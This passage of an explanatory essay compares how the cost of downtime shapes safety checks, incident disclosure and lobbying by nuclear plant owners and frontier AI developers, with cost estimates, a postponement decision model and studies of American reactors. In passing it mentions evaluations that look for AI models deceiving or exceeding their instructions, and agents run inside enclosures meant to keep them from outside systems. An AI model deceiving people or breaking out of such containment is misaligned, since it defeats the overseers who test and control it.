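# How the cost of interruption affects safety testing, incident reporting and lobbying in nuclear power and AI

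## The argument and the terms it needs

Owners of nuclear power plants and of the large computing clusters that run artificial intelligence (AI) spend most of their money before the first sale. A reactor costs billions of dollars to build and comparatively little to fuel. A cluster costs billions in chips, buildings and power connections, and its owner earns that back only while the chips are in use. An idle day is therefore expensive in both industries, and people disagree about how this affects safety. Some regulators and critics expect owners to put off safety checks, say little about incidents and resist stricter rules. Others, including some economists, expect owners to take more care, because an accident stops a plant for far longer than an inspection does.

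Downtime is time when a plant, a training run or a product could be working but is not. Each day of downtime costs the owner the daily margin, which is the revenue lost that day minus the costs saved by not running. A reactor saves very little when it stops, because fuel is a small part of its costs, and wages, security and debt payments continue. Sunk cost is money already spent that stopping or closing would not recover. Strictly, it is no reason to run, since the money is gone either way. It matters indirectly, because it bought a machine with a high daily margin and because the lenders and shareholders who paid for the machine expect to see it working.

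The argument that costly downtime harms safety has several steps, and each could be wrong independently of the others. A firm that has invested heavily has to operate to earn the money back, so each day of interruption costs it that day's margin. Safety work can interrupt operation in several ways. A check may require a stop, or reveal a fault that requires a longer one. An incident report may lead to inspections, a shutdown order or the loss of customers. A stricter rule may add checks and refits in every later year. Proponents of the argument predict that the firm will respond to these three risks, respectively, by giving in to schedule pressure (pressure to shorten, postpone or skip a safety check to meet a deadline), by practising selective disclosure (reporting some safety information while withholding, delaying or softening the rest), and by lobbying against the rule.

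Nuclear regulators set out all of this in 2001, when several countries were opening their electricity markets to competition. This turned some reactors into merchant plants, which earn market prices instead of rates that a regulator sets to cover their costs. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Regulatory Challenges Arising from Competition in Electricity Markets*, regulators from seven countries expected extra pressure to keep reactors running when prices were highest. They warned that relentless cost pressure might lead workers to suppress reports of safety problems or censor themselves. They also foresaw operators resisting safety refits, and pressure on regulators not to order shutdowns, since an owner facing a long one might close the plant for good. The group offered these as possibilities to watch for. It thought it too early to judge the overall effect, and cited an earlier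 study by the agency that had concluded safety and economic performance were complementary.

The rival prediction starts from the same daily margin. When American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers, some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety, and others claimed that they would manage the reactors better (Hausman 2014, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*). The second group reasoned that companies would work hard to avoid costly shutdowns, according to Hausman's 2011 working paper. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman explained that an unsafe event costs the owner lost profits as well as repairs, and that a merchant plant has a great deal of profit to lose. A utility whose regulated rates cover its costs has less to lose.

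The same reasoning can apply to reporting and lobbying. An owner who hides an incident risks a longer shutdown if the regulator finds out and stops trusting the owner. An accident at one plant can also shut down others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors and can order them to shut down. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, it imposed new training, refits and inspections across the industry, and some plants stood idle for years. A careful owner may therefore have reason to lobby for strict rules for careless owners.

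Hausman says the rival view depends on a regulator able to shut down plants it deems unsafe, and may fail at a plant close to retirement, whose owner has few future profits to protect. Hausman adds that limited liability, which caps what owners can lose, weakens the view because others bear part of an accident's harm. In American law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 explicitly caps the nuclear industry's liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to it, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes in a discussion of what AI law might borrow.

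Both predictions can be right about different decisions. A leaking pipe that will probably stop the plant next month is worth fixing now on commercial grounds alone. A check is harder to justify commercially if it will very likely find nothing, is certain to lose two weeks of output, and guards against an event so rare that a manager who skips the check will probably retire before it happens. A simple formal model can be used to work out when an owner would choose a certain short stop over an unlikely long one. Even without the model, we can see that commercial self-interest protects best against frequent, moderately expensive failures, and least against rare catastrophes whose harm falls mostly on other people.

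### How a reactor runs and stops

Most American reactors run steadily at full power rather than following daily changes in demand. Every 18 to 24 months, usually in spring or autumn, the operator shuts the reactor down to refuel it, and often schedules other noncritical maintenance for the same weeks to minimise downtime, according to *U.S. nuclear outages this summer were higher than in summer 2015* (Johnson and Slater-Thompson, 2016), an analysis for the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). A shutdown like this, which the owner schedules in advance, is a planned outage. A forced outage is a shutdown that a fault or an order makes necessary.

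Refuelling outages lasted about 12 weeks in the early 1990s and fewer than six by the time Johnson and Slater-Thompson wrote. That spring the average was 29 days. One reactor in Illinois restarted after 11 days, a record for its type, but two others were shut for 100 and 101 days while their owners replaced damaged bolts inside the reactor. An owner who dreads an inspection may worry more about the problems it could reveal than about the days it takes.

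EIA's *U.S. summer nuclear outages declined in 2024, returning to 2022 levels* (2024) gives similar, more recent averages of 38 days in 2023 and 34 days in the first seven months of 2024. Forced outages are more numerous but usually shorter. The EIA counted 39 of them in 2024 up to 21 October. They lasted between one and 59 days, the longest after two transformers caught fire at a plant in Louisiana. For the autumn of 2025, NukeWorker's *Fall 2025 recap*, a tally on a trade forum and so a weaker source, gives 647 reactor-days of planned outage and 171 of forced outage. If those figures are roughly right, owners choose most of the downtime in an ordinary season and can try to shorten it.

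The refuelling outage also gives people access to parts that are otherwise unreachable because of heat, pressure and radiation. An NRC inspection procedure ties four checks to the outage: the condition of welds, the openings in the lid of the reactor vessel, corrosion from the boric acid in the cooling water, and the thin tubes of the steam generators. The NRC budgets only about 86 hours per reactor for its own inspectors to cover all four. They inspect the lid openings and the tubes during outages in which the owner has scheduled that work, so the owner partly determines when they come. In 2001, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio sought to postpone an inspection of lid openings, in the best-known American case of schedule pressure.

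Between outages, a reactor's licence can require it to shut down. Each reactor has limiting conditions for operation, which are the lowest levels of equipment performance at which it may safely run. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if a reactor fails to meet one of these conditions, its owner must shut it down or take a remedial action that the licence permits. The NRC says, for instance, that a plant would have to shut down quickly if a leak in its steam generator tubes reached the operating limit.

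The NRC can also modify, suspend or revoke a licence by order under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*. It can make the order effective at once if public health or safety requires it or if the violation was wilful. The owner normally has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing, and may ask the presiding officer to set aside the immediate effect. The order stands until that officer rules, so the owner cannot keep the plant running simply by contesting it.

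### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer starts with a training run that uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, during which the model learns to predict text and other data. The developer saves copies of the model during the run, so that an interrupted run can resume from the latest copy. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing software, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In this stage the model often acts as an agent, running code and using tools inside an enclosure that is supposed to keep it from reaching outside systems.

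Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and developers run them before and after release. Some measure dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and others look for deception or for a model exceeding its instructions. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Developers often release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected customers and then to the public, and they monitor its use afterwards. They can restrict or withdraw a model they host, but they cannot recall one after publishing its files for anyone to download.

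A safety check can hold up this process at any stage. A worrying result may halt a training run. Reinforcement learning may stop while engineers repair a suspect enclosure. Evaluations before release take days or weeks, during which the finished model earns nothing from the public and a competitor may launch first. Withdrawing a model after release interrupts service to paying customers.

A developer can copy a half-trained AI model and test the copy while training continues, but nobody can examine the inside of a reactor vessel at full power. Delay from AI testing therefore comes mostly from waiting for the results before taking the next step. Under schedule pressure, a developer shortens the test or goes ahead before the results are in, while a reactor owner puts off the outage. The cost of stopping also differs, because chips from a paused training run can serve customers or train something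 else, whereas a stopped reactor has no other use.

### Limits of the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Much of this literature concerns weapons, arms races and treaties, and the works on domestic safety regulation are relatively new. The differences cited most often are that AI is intangible software, advances very fast, is led by private companies whereas states once led nuclear research, is hard for outsiders to monitor, and lacks the agreement about risks that governments reached after Hiroshima. Hatz does not think these differences make the comparison worthless, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

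Some of the objections are weaker if the comparison excludes nuclear weapons. *Catastrophic Liability* explicitly excludes them and treats civil nuclear power as the closest parallel. Civil power also suits a question about downtime, because a warhead earns no daily profit that an interruption could reduce. But the comparison between power stations and AI developers is still weak in some ways that matter here.

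Reactor designs change slowly, so anyone checking whether owners have cut corners can compare outages at the same plants over decades. A frontier model is replaced within months, and a test that was adequate for the old model may miss what the new one can do. If a developer tests its latest model for two weeks after testing the previous one for six, it may have yielded to schedule pressure, or it may have automated the work.

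Nuclear power also has a fuller public record of interruptions than AI. The EIA uses NRC data to publish the status of each commercial reactor every day. Its *Nuclear plants reported few outages in the first three weeks of January* (2026) reports that outages averaged 2.0 gigawatts in that period, around 2% of the fleet. AI has no comparable record of halted training runs or curtailed evaluations, so outsiders depend on developers' own accounts, journalists, departing employees and whichever evaluators the developers let in.

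The largest gap is in legal power. No American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, or has a comparable standing power to suspend work on them. Nuclear regulators also use safety cases, which are structured arguments from the operator that a plant is safe enough, to judge whether it complies with the rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses the possibility of using them for AI. The gap in legal power matters for the rival prediction because the fear of a long shutdown is strongest where someone can order one. For an AI developer, that fear has to come mainly from customers, courts, investors, or the staff's own alarm at what a model has done.

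### What would count as evidence

Showing that the cost of downtime led a firm to act unsafely requires evidence of a financial motive, a specific decision, and a link between them. The motive is the easiest to show but proves the least, because nearly every owner has it nearly all the time. The decision might be to move a date, cut a test short, file a report late or incomplete, or oppose a rule. Evidence of the link is usually missing. It can come from internal documents or testimony showing that the people deciding weighed lost revenue against the safety check, or from a statistical comparison showing that firms with more to lose from downtime behave differently from otherwise similar firms with less to lose.

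Without the link, innocent explanations remain possible. An owner may move maintenance from August to October because, as Karney (2012) points out, electricity markets reward owners for deferring work that reduces output until demand is lower, which saves production costs. If the equipment can safely wait, this is ordinary scheduling. A developer may withhold details of a security flaw because publishing them would help attackers, and a firm may oppose a rule because it sincerely thinks the rule is useless. Schedule pressure can also come from sources other than lost revenue. *Invisible Risk* (Saarinen, 2026) likens today's AI industry to the early civil nuclear industry, with its weak regulation and suppressed warnings, and uses the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as its main case. Political pressure was among the causes of that disaster, which happened at a Soviet state plant with no shareholders.

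A shutdown, like a delay, can be interpreted in more than one way. American reactors had had 51 outages of more than a year by 2006, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (2006). *Reactors Prone to Long Closings, Study Finds* (Wald, 2006), in the *New York Times*, reported that 36 of these were to restore an adequate level of safety, 11 to replace major components and four to repair damage. The advocacy group blamed the outages on owners who had not found and fixed problems in time, and on an NRC that had failed to notice. Nuclear Notes (2006), an industry blog, replied by quoting a spokesman who said that many of the shutdowns were self-imposed and proved that "we only operate when we believe we can operate safely". Both descriptions can fit the same outage, because an owner may neglect a fault for years and then voluntarily shut the reactor down to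 repair it. The difference between neglect and care depends on when the owner first knew of the fault and what it did between then and the shutdown.

The same test applies to AI developers that halt work at their own expense. Such a halt is evidence against the simple form of the argument, and it is stronger evidence if the developer stopped before outsiders knew of the problem. Concealment is harder to measure, because the known incidents are those that somebody failed to hide or chose to reveal. If few cover-ups are known, the industry may rarely hide incidents, or it may hide them well.

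## What stopping costs, and how an owner weighs it against an accident

### A stopped reactor

A reactor with a capacity of 1,000 megawatts (MW) produces 24,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a day at full power. At an illustrative price of $40 per MWh, it earns its owner $960,000 a day. Stopping the reactor saves little besides fuel. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) puts fuel at only about 30% of the running costs of American plants, with most of the rest going on wages. Running costs at the median plant were 1.81 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1990, so fuel cost roughly $5 per MWh at the prices of the time. If fuel costs $7 per MWh today, the owner loses $33 on each MWh the plant does not produce, or about $0.8m a day.

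The margin rises and falls by a larger percentage than the price of power. It would be $1.75m at $80 per MWh and $0.3m at $20, so a week of inspection costs the owner more than five times as much when power is scarce and its price is high.

A utility with regulated rates loses money differently, because it must still supply its customers and so has to buy or generate replacement power. Rust and Rothwell put the cost of that power at about $1m a day for a reactor of this size in the mid-1990s. The state commission that sets the utility's rates decides whether shareholders or customers pay. The same loss of output can therefore cost the owners of two identical reactors very different amounts.

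Either way, the owner cannot recover the lost output. The unburned fuel stays in the reactor for later use, but the licence expires on a fixed date, which the owner cannot extend to make up for the stopped days.

### A stopped training run

When an AI developer stops work, its chips sit idle, its revenue is delayed and it loses its lead over competitors. Suppose a developer has bought $20bn of chips that will be obsolete in five years. If the cost is spread evenly, the chips depreciate by about $11m a day, whether or not they are in use. A pause doesn't cause that depreciation, but each day of it wastes one of the roughly 1,800 days of use that the developer bought, at about $11m each.

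Actual spending in 2026 was several times larger. In October, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a prospectus (a form called an S-1) before selling shares to the public for the first time. The company reported first-half revenue of $16.3bn, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), and computing costs of $8.95bn, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). That is about $90m of revenue and $49m of computing a day. Interim figures in a prospectus are usually unaudited. The filing's net loss of $80.7bn is a poor guide to the cost of stopping, because $72.4bn of it was an accounting charge that reflected the company's rising valuation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8bn, or about $183m a day. That figure came from Bloomberg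 and is also best treated as unaudited.

Anthropic rents much of its computing power on terms that make it expensive to leave idle. It has promised at least $114.5bn to Google, $110bn to Amazon and $44.9bn to Microsoft over several years, and owes most of this however little capacity it uses. It will also pay the company SpaceXAI about $3.1bn a month once all the capacity arrives, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is roughly $100m a day. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI arrangement on 90 days' notice after early 2027.

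Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary with what is counted. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives at least $417bn, while the New York Times counted up to $807bn by including contracts that depend on conditions such as delivery. According to *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Reuters gave at least $518bn, about 80% of which either can't be cancelled or must be paid regardless of use. A developer with commitments like these has costs like those of a reactor owner, who pays most of the bill whether or not the reactor runs.

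OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. It submitted share-offering documents confidentially in June 2026 and later postponed the offering, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. The company's own projections, which the Financial Times saw, included $36bn of revenue in 2026 and $856bn of spending on computing from 2026 to 2030, an average of about $470m a day. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a repost that relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a year) at about $50bn at the end of November, or about $137m a day. All of these numbers are unaudited, and the November figure comes from a weak source. A figure of $70bn that circulated in September was about $20bn too high, apparently because it included partners' gross revenue.

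A training pause delays the developer's next model, but customers keep paying for existing ones. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so new models matter to sales. But most of those customers would presumably have put up with an older model for a few more weeks. If we arbitrarily assume that a new model raises sales by 10%, each day of delay costs Anthropic about $18m in revenue at its third-quarter rate. Adding that to the cost of idle chips would count some of the loss twice, because chips are valuable partly for the revenue of the models they train.

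| What stops | Amount per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A 1,000 MW reactor | $0.8m of margin | Illustrative: $40 per MWh, less $7 for fuel |
| $20bn of chips | $11m of depreciation | Illustrative: five-year life |
| Release of a model that would raise Anthropic's sales by 10% | $18m of delayed revenue | Illustrative 10%; unaudited third-quarter revenue |
| All of Anthropic's computing | $49m of cost | First half of 2026, probably unaudited |
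| All of Anthropic's sales | $90m of revenue | First half of 2026, probably unaudited |
| All of OpenAI's sales | $137m of revenue | Annualised, November 2026, unaudited press figure |

The cost of losing a lead is the hardest to estimate. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after it launched GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. Customers who switch this easily may leave a developer that launches late, but they may also return once it launches. Launching on time doesn't guarantee growth either. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2, had a cool reception, and revenue stayed flat. Falling prices add some urgency, because a late model has to sell for less. AI prices have dropped by 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar figures quoted by Yeni Şafak, while electricity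 prices have no such steady downward trend.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also told investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors, Yeni Şafak reports. Companies list every plausible danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic knew pauses were costly, but not that the cost changed a decision. In the same document, the company disclosed that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft.

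That month probably cost less than a month of idle computing, because the chips could do other work. A developer that switches them to another job loses only the difference in value between that job and the paused work. OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026 applied to reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, so the company could presumably keep using many of its chips. Switching saves less if no other job is ready. If the fault is in a model already on sale, withdrawing it costs revenue immediately, much as stopping a reactor does.

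### Money already spent

A rational owner ignores what the plant cost to build and compares only future revenue with future costs. Rothwell and Rust (1995), in *On the Optimal Lifetime of Nuclear Power Plants*, show how much this can matter. In 1990 electricity from the median American nuclear plant cost 4.69 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 2.76 cents from the median coal plant. But the nuclear figure included 2.79 cents of capital-related charges, mostly for recovering construction costs that closing would not bring back. Counting only the costs that an owner could still avoid, nuclear power cost 1.81 cents and coal 2.25, so it paid to keep the nuclear plants running.

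The same reasoning applies to a safety check. If one owner spent $10bn on a reactor and another spent $2bn on an identical one, both lose $0.8m for each day of inspection, so the first has no stronger commercial reason to refuse. If the first owner does resist more, the cause must be something other than the construction cost.

One explanation is that plants that are expensive to build tend to be cheap to run. Suppose a gas-fired plant of the same size sells electricity for $40 per MWh and spends $30 of that on fuel. When it stops, it saves the fuel, so it loses only $10 per MWh, or $0.24m a day, less than a third of the reactor's loss.

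Debt also makes stopping costly, because lenders expect payment on fixed dates whether or not the plant is working. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports from the filing that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on customer usage while much of its infrastructure bill is fixed, so slower growth could strain its cash and increase the risk of default. The company's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. But it had about $132bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so a pause of a few weeks would hardly have threatened its payments. OpenAI looks more exposed. It expects to spend $278bn more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030, and the $122bn it raised in March could run out in 2028. It therefore depends on investors' confidence, which a long pause might weaken.

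A state commission may let a regulated utility recover construction costs through electricity prices while its plant operates, but refuse once the utility abandons the plant. Rust and Rothwell cite earlier economists who thought this could make managers reluctant to abandon a project. For such a utility, part of the construction cost is not fully sunk, because operating the plant helps to recover it.

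Managers may also defend their own past decisions. People sometimes put more into a failing project because they chose it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. A manager who argued for a $10bn reactor may put off a year of repairs because it is embarrassing to admit that the reactor needs them. This motive is plausible, but showing that it explains a particular postponement would take documents or testimony about the manager.

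### The decision rule

Suppose an owner must decide whether to carry out a safety check now or postpone it to the next planned outage, when the reactor will be idle anyway. Doing it now needs *n* extra days of shutdown at a daily margin of *m*, and so costs *nm*. Waiting adds *p* to the chance of a serious fault. If the fault occurs, the owner pays *R* in repairs and penalties and loses *D* days of operation, a total of *R + mD*. An owner who cares only about expected profit multiplies that loss by its probability, and postpones the check if

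*nm* > *p*(*R + mD*).

Rearranging this condition shows that the owner postpones whenever *p* is below *nm*/(*R + mD*). In an illustrative case, the check takes 20 days, each day offline costs $0.8m, and the fault would cost $200m in repairs and penalties plus two years (730 days) of lost operation. The check then costs $16m and the fault $784m, so the owner postpones if the added risk is below 2.0%. At a risk of 1%, the owner expects to lose $7.8m by waiting and $16m by checking, and so waits.

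The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If the fault would also cause $5bn of damage to neighbours and the public, the full loss is $5.784bn, and waiting is worthwhile only if the added risk is below 0.28%. If the added risk is between 0.28% and 2.0%, an owner who considers only profit postpones a check that would be worth doing if everyone's losses were counted.

Limited liability is one reason for this gap, because when victims' claims bankrupt a company, its shareholders normally do not have to pay the rest. Rust and Rothwell put the Price-Anderson Act's cap on compensation for a major accident at $665m, which they call unrealistically low. They conclude that owners have too little reason to invest in safety unless a regulator makes them. The accident at Three Mile Island, which released little radiation, cost over $4bn in cleanup, liability and litigation.

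Anthropic could absorb losses much larger than $665m, so it would pay ordinary claims itself. Limited liability matters to such a developer mainly for damage that exceeds its assets or that nobody can trace to it in court. Insurance may not cover losses beyond those assets. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps for the whole industry, to cover.

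Owners can choose to count some of the harm to others. Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside those of affected people and a public-benefit purpose, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). In the example, a board that gave outsiders' losses full weight would apply the 0.28% limit, but the directors' duty does not specify how much weight to give those losses. Thezvi, who read the same prospectus, thought Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

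### Why time and money work differently

Doubling the daily margin to $1.6m doubles the cost of the check to $32m. It also makes the two-year shutdown more expensive, which raises the cost of the fault to $1.368bn. The limit therefore rises only from 2.0% to 2.3%, so the owner is slightly more willing to postpone the check, even though it costs twice as much.

At the original margin, the owner rejects a $10m safety measure that needs no downtime, such as extra training or a stock of spare parts, if it would reduce the risk by less than 1.3% ($10m divided by $784m). Doubling the margin makes the fault more expensive but doesn't change the cost of the measure, so the limit falls to 0.7% and the owner adopts the measure more readily.

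| | Margin of $0.8m a day | Margin of $1.6m a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20-day check, owner's losses only | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 20-day check, with $5bn of harm to others | 0.28% | 0.50% |
| $10m measure without downtime, owner's losses only | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| $10m measure without downtime, with $5bn of harm to others | 0.17% | 0.16% |

*Each percentage is the reduction in risk below which the measure is not worth its cost.*

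Costly downtime therefore gives owners more reason to spend money on safety and less reason to stop operating for it. Both of the opposing predictions about owners' behaviour follow from this calculation. An owner with a high margin may hire more engineers and buy better monitoring, but also resist shutting down for an inspection. A researcher would think such an owner careful if they looked only at its safety budget, but careless if they looked only at its postponed inspections.

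The effect of downtime on postponement depends on *R*. If the only cost of a fault were lost operation, the margin would cancel out of the rule. The owner would compare 20 certain days of downtime with 730 possible ones, and the limit would be 20/730, or 2.7%, at any margin. The margin matters because repair costs and penalties do not rise with it. The higher the margin, the smaller a $200m bill is relative to the cost of the check, so fixed penalties deter postponement least where downtime is most expensive.

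The public's limit, which counts harm to others, also rises, from 0.28% to 0.50%, because a shutdown costs the public more when electricity is more valuable. A longer wait may then be reasonable. The owner and the public still disagree over a range of risks, but the owner's limit is now under five times the public's, down from about seven.

OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. For a developer that can rent more chips, this overhead only costs money. If chips are scarce, it also slows the work. If it applied to a whole training run, a job that took 100 days on a fixed cluster would take about 120. High margins also give owners a reason to spend money to save time, for example by hiring extra inspection crews to finish sooner. Whether that harms safety depends on how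 well the crews do the inspection in the shorter time.

### Where the rule needs adjusting

Postponing saves the full $16m only if the check will be nearly free later. If it needs 20 extra days whenever the owner does it, a year's delay at 8% interest saves only about $1.2m, and the owner's limit falls from 2.0% to 0.15%. So an owner is most tempted to postpone a check when a planned outage is a few months away.

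A regulator can change the calculation even if no accident happens. If waiting carries a 5% chance that inspectors will notice the fault and order a 100-day shutdown, it adds $4m to the owner's expected loss, and the limit falls to 1.5%. A plant's age can matter more. If a reactor has only 100 days left before retirement, a fault can take away at most those 100 days of operation, and the limit rises to 5.7%. Hausman makes this point about plants close to retirement.

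Postponing a check is sometimes sensible even for someone who counts the harm to every victim. Rust and Rothwell quote a 1986 NRC estimate of a 12% chance of a severe or catastrophic accident somewhere in the American fleet within 20 years. With about 100 reactors, that is roughly 0.006% per reactor per year. If a 20-day check removed one reactor's risk for a whole year and did nothing else, the accident would have to cost over $250bn for the check to be worth $16m. Most checks are easier to justify because they also catch smaller faults or take only a day or two.

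An owner that has run a reactor for 30 years without a serious fault cannot tell from its records whether waiting adds 0.2% or 2% to the chance of an accident, and the decision whether to stop depends on which it is. Managers therefore have to rely on engineers' judgement, and may prefer the engineer whose estimate lets the plant keep running.

An AI developer's willingness to test depends heavily on how long an incident would stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a two-week test delays a new model at a cost of $20m a day, or $280m in total, and that an incident would cost $1bn in compensation and repairs. If an incident would also stop the developer for two weeks at the same daily cost, the developer would skip any test that lowered the probability of an incident by less than 22 percentage points. If an incident would stop it for a year, that threshold falls to 3.4 points. The fear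 of being stopped therefore gives a developer much less reason to test when stops are short and nobody else can order a longer one.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the developer, because the daily cost may differ between the two cases. A test delays a future model, whereas an incident may take an existing one off sale, which loses more revenue per day. A firm with large sales and a single flagship product therefore has more reason to test than the example implies.

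### How reactor owners responded to Three Mile Island

Rust and Rothwell built a more realistic model of this choice and fitted it to what American owners did. They treated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as a natural experiment, because it led to much stricter regulation of existing reactors. Their data recorded how 116 reactors operated each month from 1975 to 1993. They compared 1975–79 with 1984–93 and left out the years between, when owners were installing refits the NRC had ordered.

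In the model, an owner chooses among eight actions each month. It can close the plant for good, refuel it, shut it down temporarily, or run it at one of five levels of output. Before choosing, it knows what the plant did last month, how long it has been running or refuelling, and whether there are signs of trouble that call for a forced outage. The owner picks the action with the highest value, where

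value = profit this month + discounted expected value of the following months.

A plant earns nothing while it refuels, but refuelling lowers the risk of forced outages later, so an owner who looked only one month ahead would keep putting it off. Economists solve this kind of problem with dynamic programming. The best choice in each month depends on what the plant will be worth the next month, so they start with the final month of the 40-year licence, when the owner has to close the plant, and work back one month at a time.

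Rust and Rothwell did not have the owners' accounts, so they inferred profits from behaviour. They assumed that owners maximised expected profit, then estimated the profit figures that would make the observed choices most likely. These figures include anything that made an action unattractive to owners, such as fines and regulators' displeasure. The estimated cost of running a reactor imprudently was significantly higher after the accident, which is how a strict regulator should affect owners under the rival prediction.

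After 1979 the NRC required more maintenance and inspection during refuelling outages, and the average outage grew by about 22 days. Owners responded by lengthening the planned refuelling cycle from 12 months to 18. If refuelling takes two months, a 12-month cycle leaves ten months of generation (83% of the time) and an 18-month cycle leaves 16 (89%). A longer cycle needs more expensive fuel, but consultants cited by Rust and Rothwell estimated that the extra output brought in $9.5m a year per plant, while the extra fuel cost $6.9m. Rust and Rothwell's model gave 12 months as the best cycle before the accident and 18 months after it, close to what owners planned.

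The change fits the rule about time and money quite well. As outages became longer, owners scheduled them less often. A plant had two refuelling outages every three years instead of one a year, and so fewer chances to do the checks that require an outage. Meanwhile, spending on people rose sharply, and the industry employed eight times as many training staff in 1989 as in 1979. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the NRC had demanded more training, and the longer cycles were a lawful way to run a reactor, not an evasion.

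It is harder to say whether safety improved overall. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from 7.4 per plant in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990, and the average time between unplanned outages doubled from 26 days to 53. But reactors spent slightly more of their time in forced outages, 10.4% after the accident against 9.4% before, because each outage lasted longer. Rust and Rothwell's estimates favoured the explanation that owners were investigating and repairing faults more thoroughly. They also considered whether longer cycles were allowing more serious faults to develop, since the time lost to forced outages rises rapidly once a reactor has gone 18 months without refuelling.

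The stricter regime eliminated over 90% of the profits owners could expect from continuing to run their existing plants. This result depends on the model being right, and the method gives profits as proportions, not dollars. Most owners kept running their plants because even a small expected profit was better than closing. Closing would not recover the construction costs, and owners would have to pay to decommission a radioactive plant. Rothwell and Rust calculate that an owner should close only when future losses exceed the cost of decommissioning.

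In their model, Rust and Rothwell assumed that owners decide when a refuelling outage starts but cannot control how long it lasts. They tried a version in which owners could control the length, but it could not explain why anyone would stay shut for longer than the minimum when each day cost about $1m. The data did not record what inspectors had found during the outages. Owners have since more than halved the average length of a refuelling outage, so they evidently have some control. The model also does not test whether owners gave safety enough weight. Rust and Rothwell assumed that owners maximised profit, and say they did not try to judge whether regulation had made owners care about accidents as much as society would want.

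Rothwell and Rust extended the model to major problems, such as a damaged reactor vessel or a long shutdown ordered by the NRC. Under a 40-year licence, an owner should pay for the repair if the plant is between two and 24 years old. After that, too few years remain to earn the money back, and the owner should close the plant. Under a 60-year licence, repair is worthwhile in all but the last 12 years. An inspection of an ageing plant may therefore reveal a fault that leads the owner to close it.

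## Whether costlier outages made American reactors less safe

Rust and Rothwell had to infer owners' motives from a model of their behaviour. Economists got a more direct test when many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. The change made a day's outage more expensive for the owners of about half the country's reactors and left the other half under the old rules.

### How half the fleet changed hands

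At the end of 1998, traditional utilities owned every American reactor. They sold 36 of the 103 between 1999 and 2002, and another 12 between 2004 and 2007, to buyers who ran them as merchant plants. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) used the sales to test whether reactors ran better when their owners had more to gain from running them.

A state commission could make a utility's shareholders pay for replacement power when a reactor stood idle, but Davis and Wolfram say that commissions rarely did. The commissions found it hard to tell bad management from bad luck, and did not want to appear to endanger safety by penalising a utility for a shutdown. A utility therefore usually lost much less than a merchant owner when a reactor stopped.

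By the end of 1990, 60 reactors in 16 states were already under schemes that rewarded performance. The owner of Diablo Canyon in California, for instance, had earned a fixed rate for each kilowatt-hour since 1988. Where such schemes continued, utilities in the comparison group also lost money when their reactors stopped, so the comparison would understate the effect of the sales.

Besides changing the cost of a day's outage, the sales gave many reactors new managers and much larger owners. By 2011, three companies controlled over a third of the country's nuclear capacity. Davis and Wolfram found that companies with more reactors ran them somewhat better, but that this explained very little of the overall gain.

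The comparison is more reliable because utilities did not choose freely which reactors to sell. Regulators in some states pressed them to sell their power plants, and in all of those states except California the sales included nuclear plants. If buyers had picked the best-run reactors, merchant plants would have looked good regardless of their owners' incentives.

### More output from the same reactors

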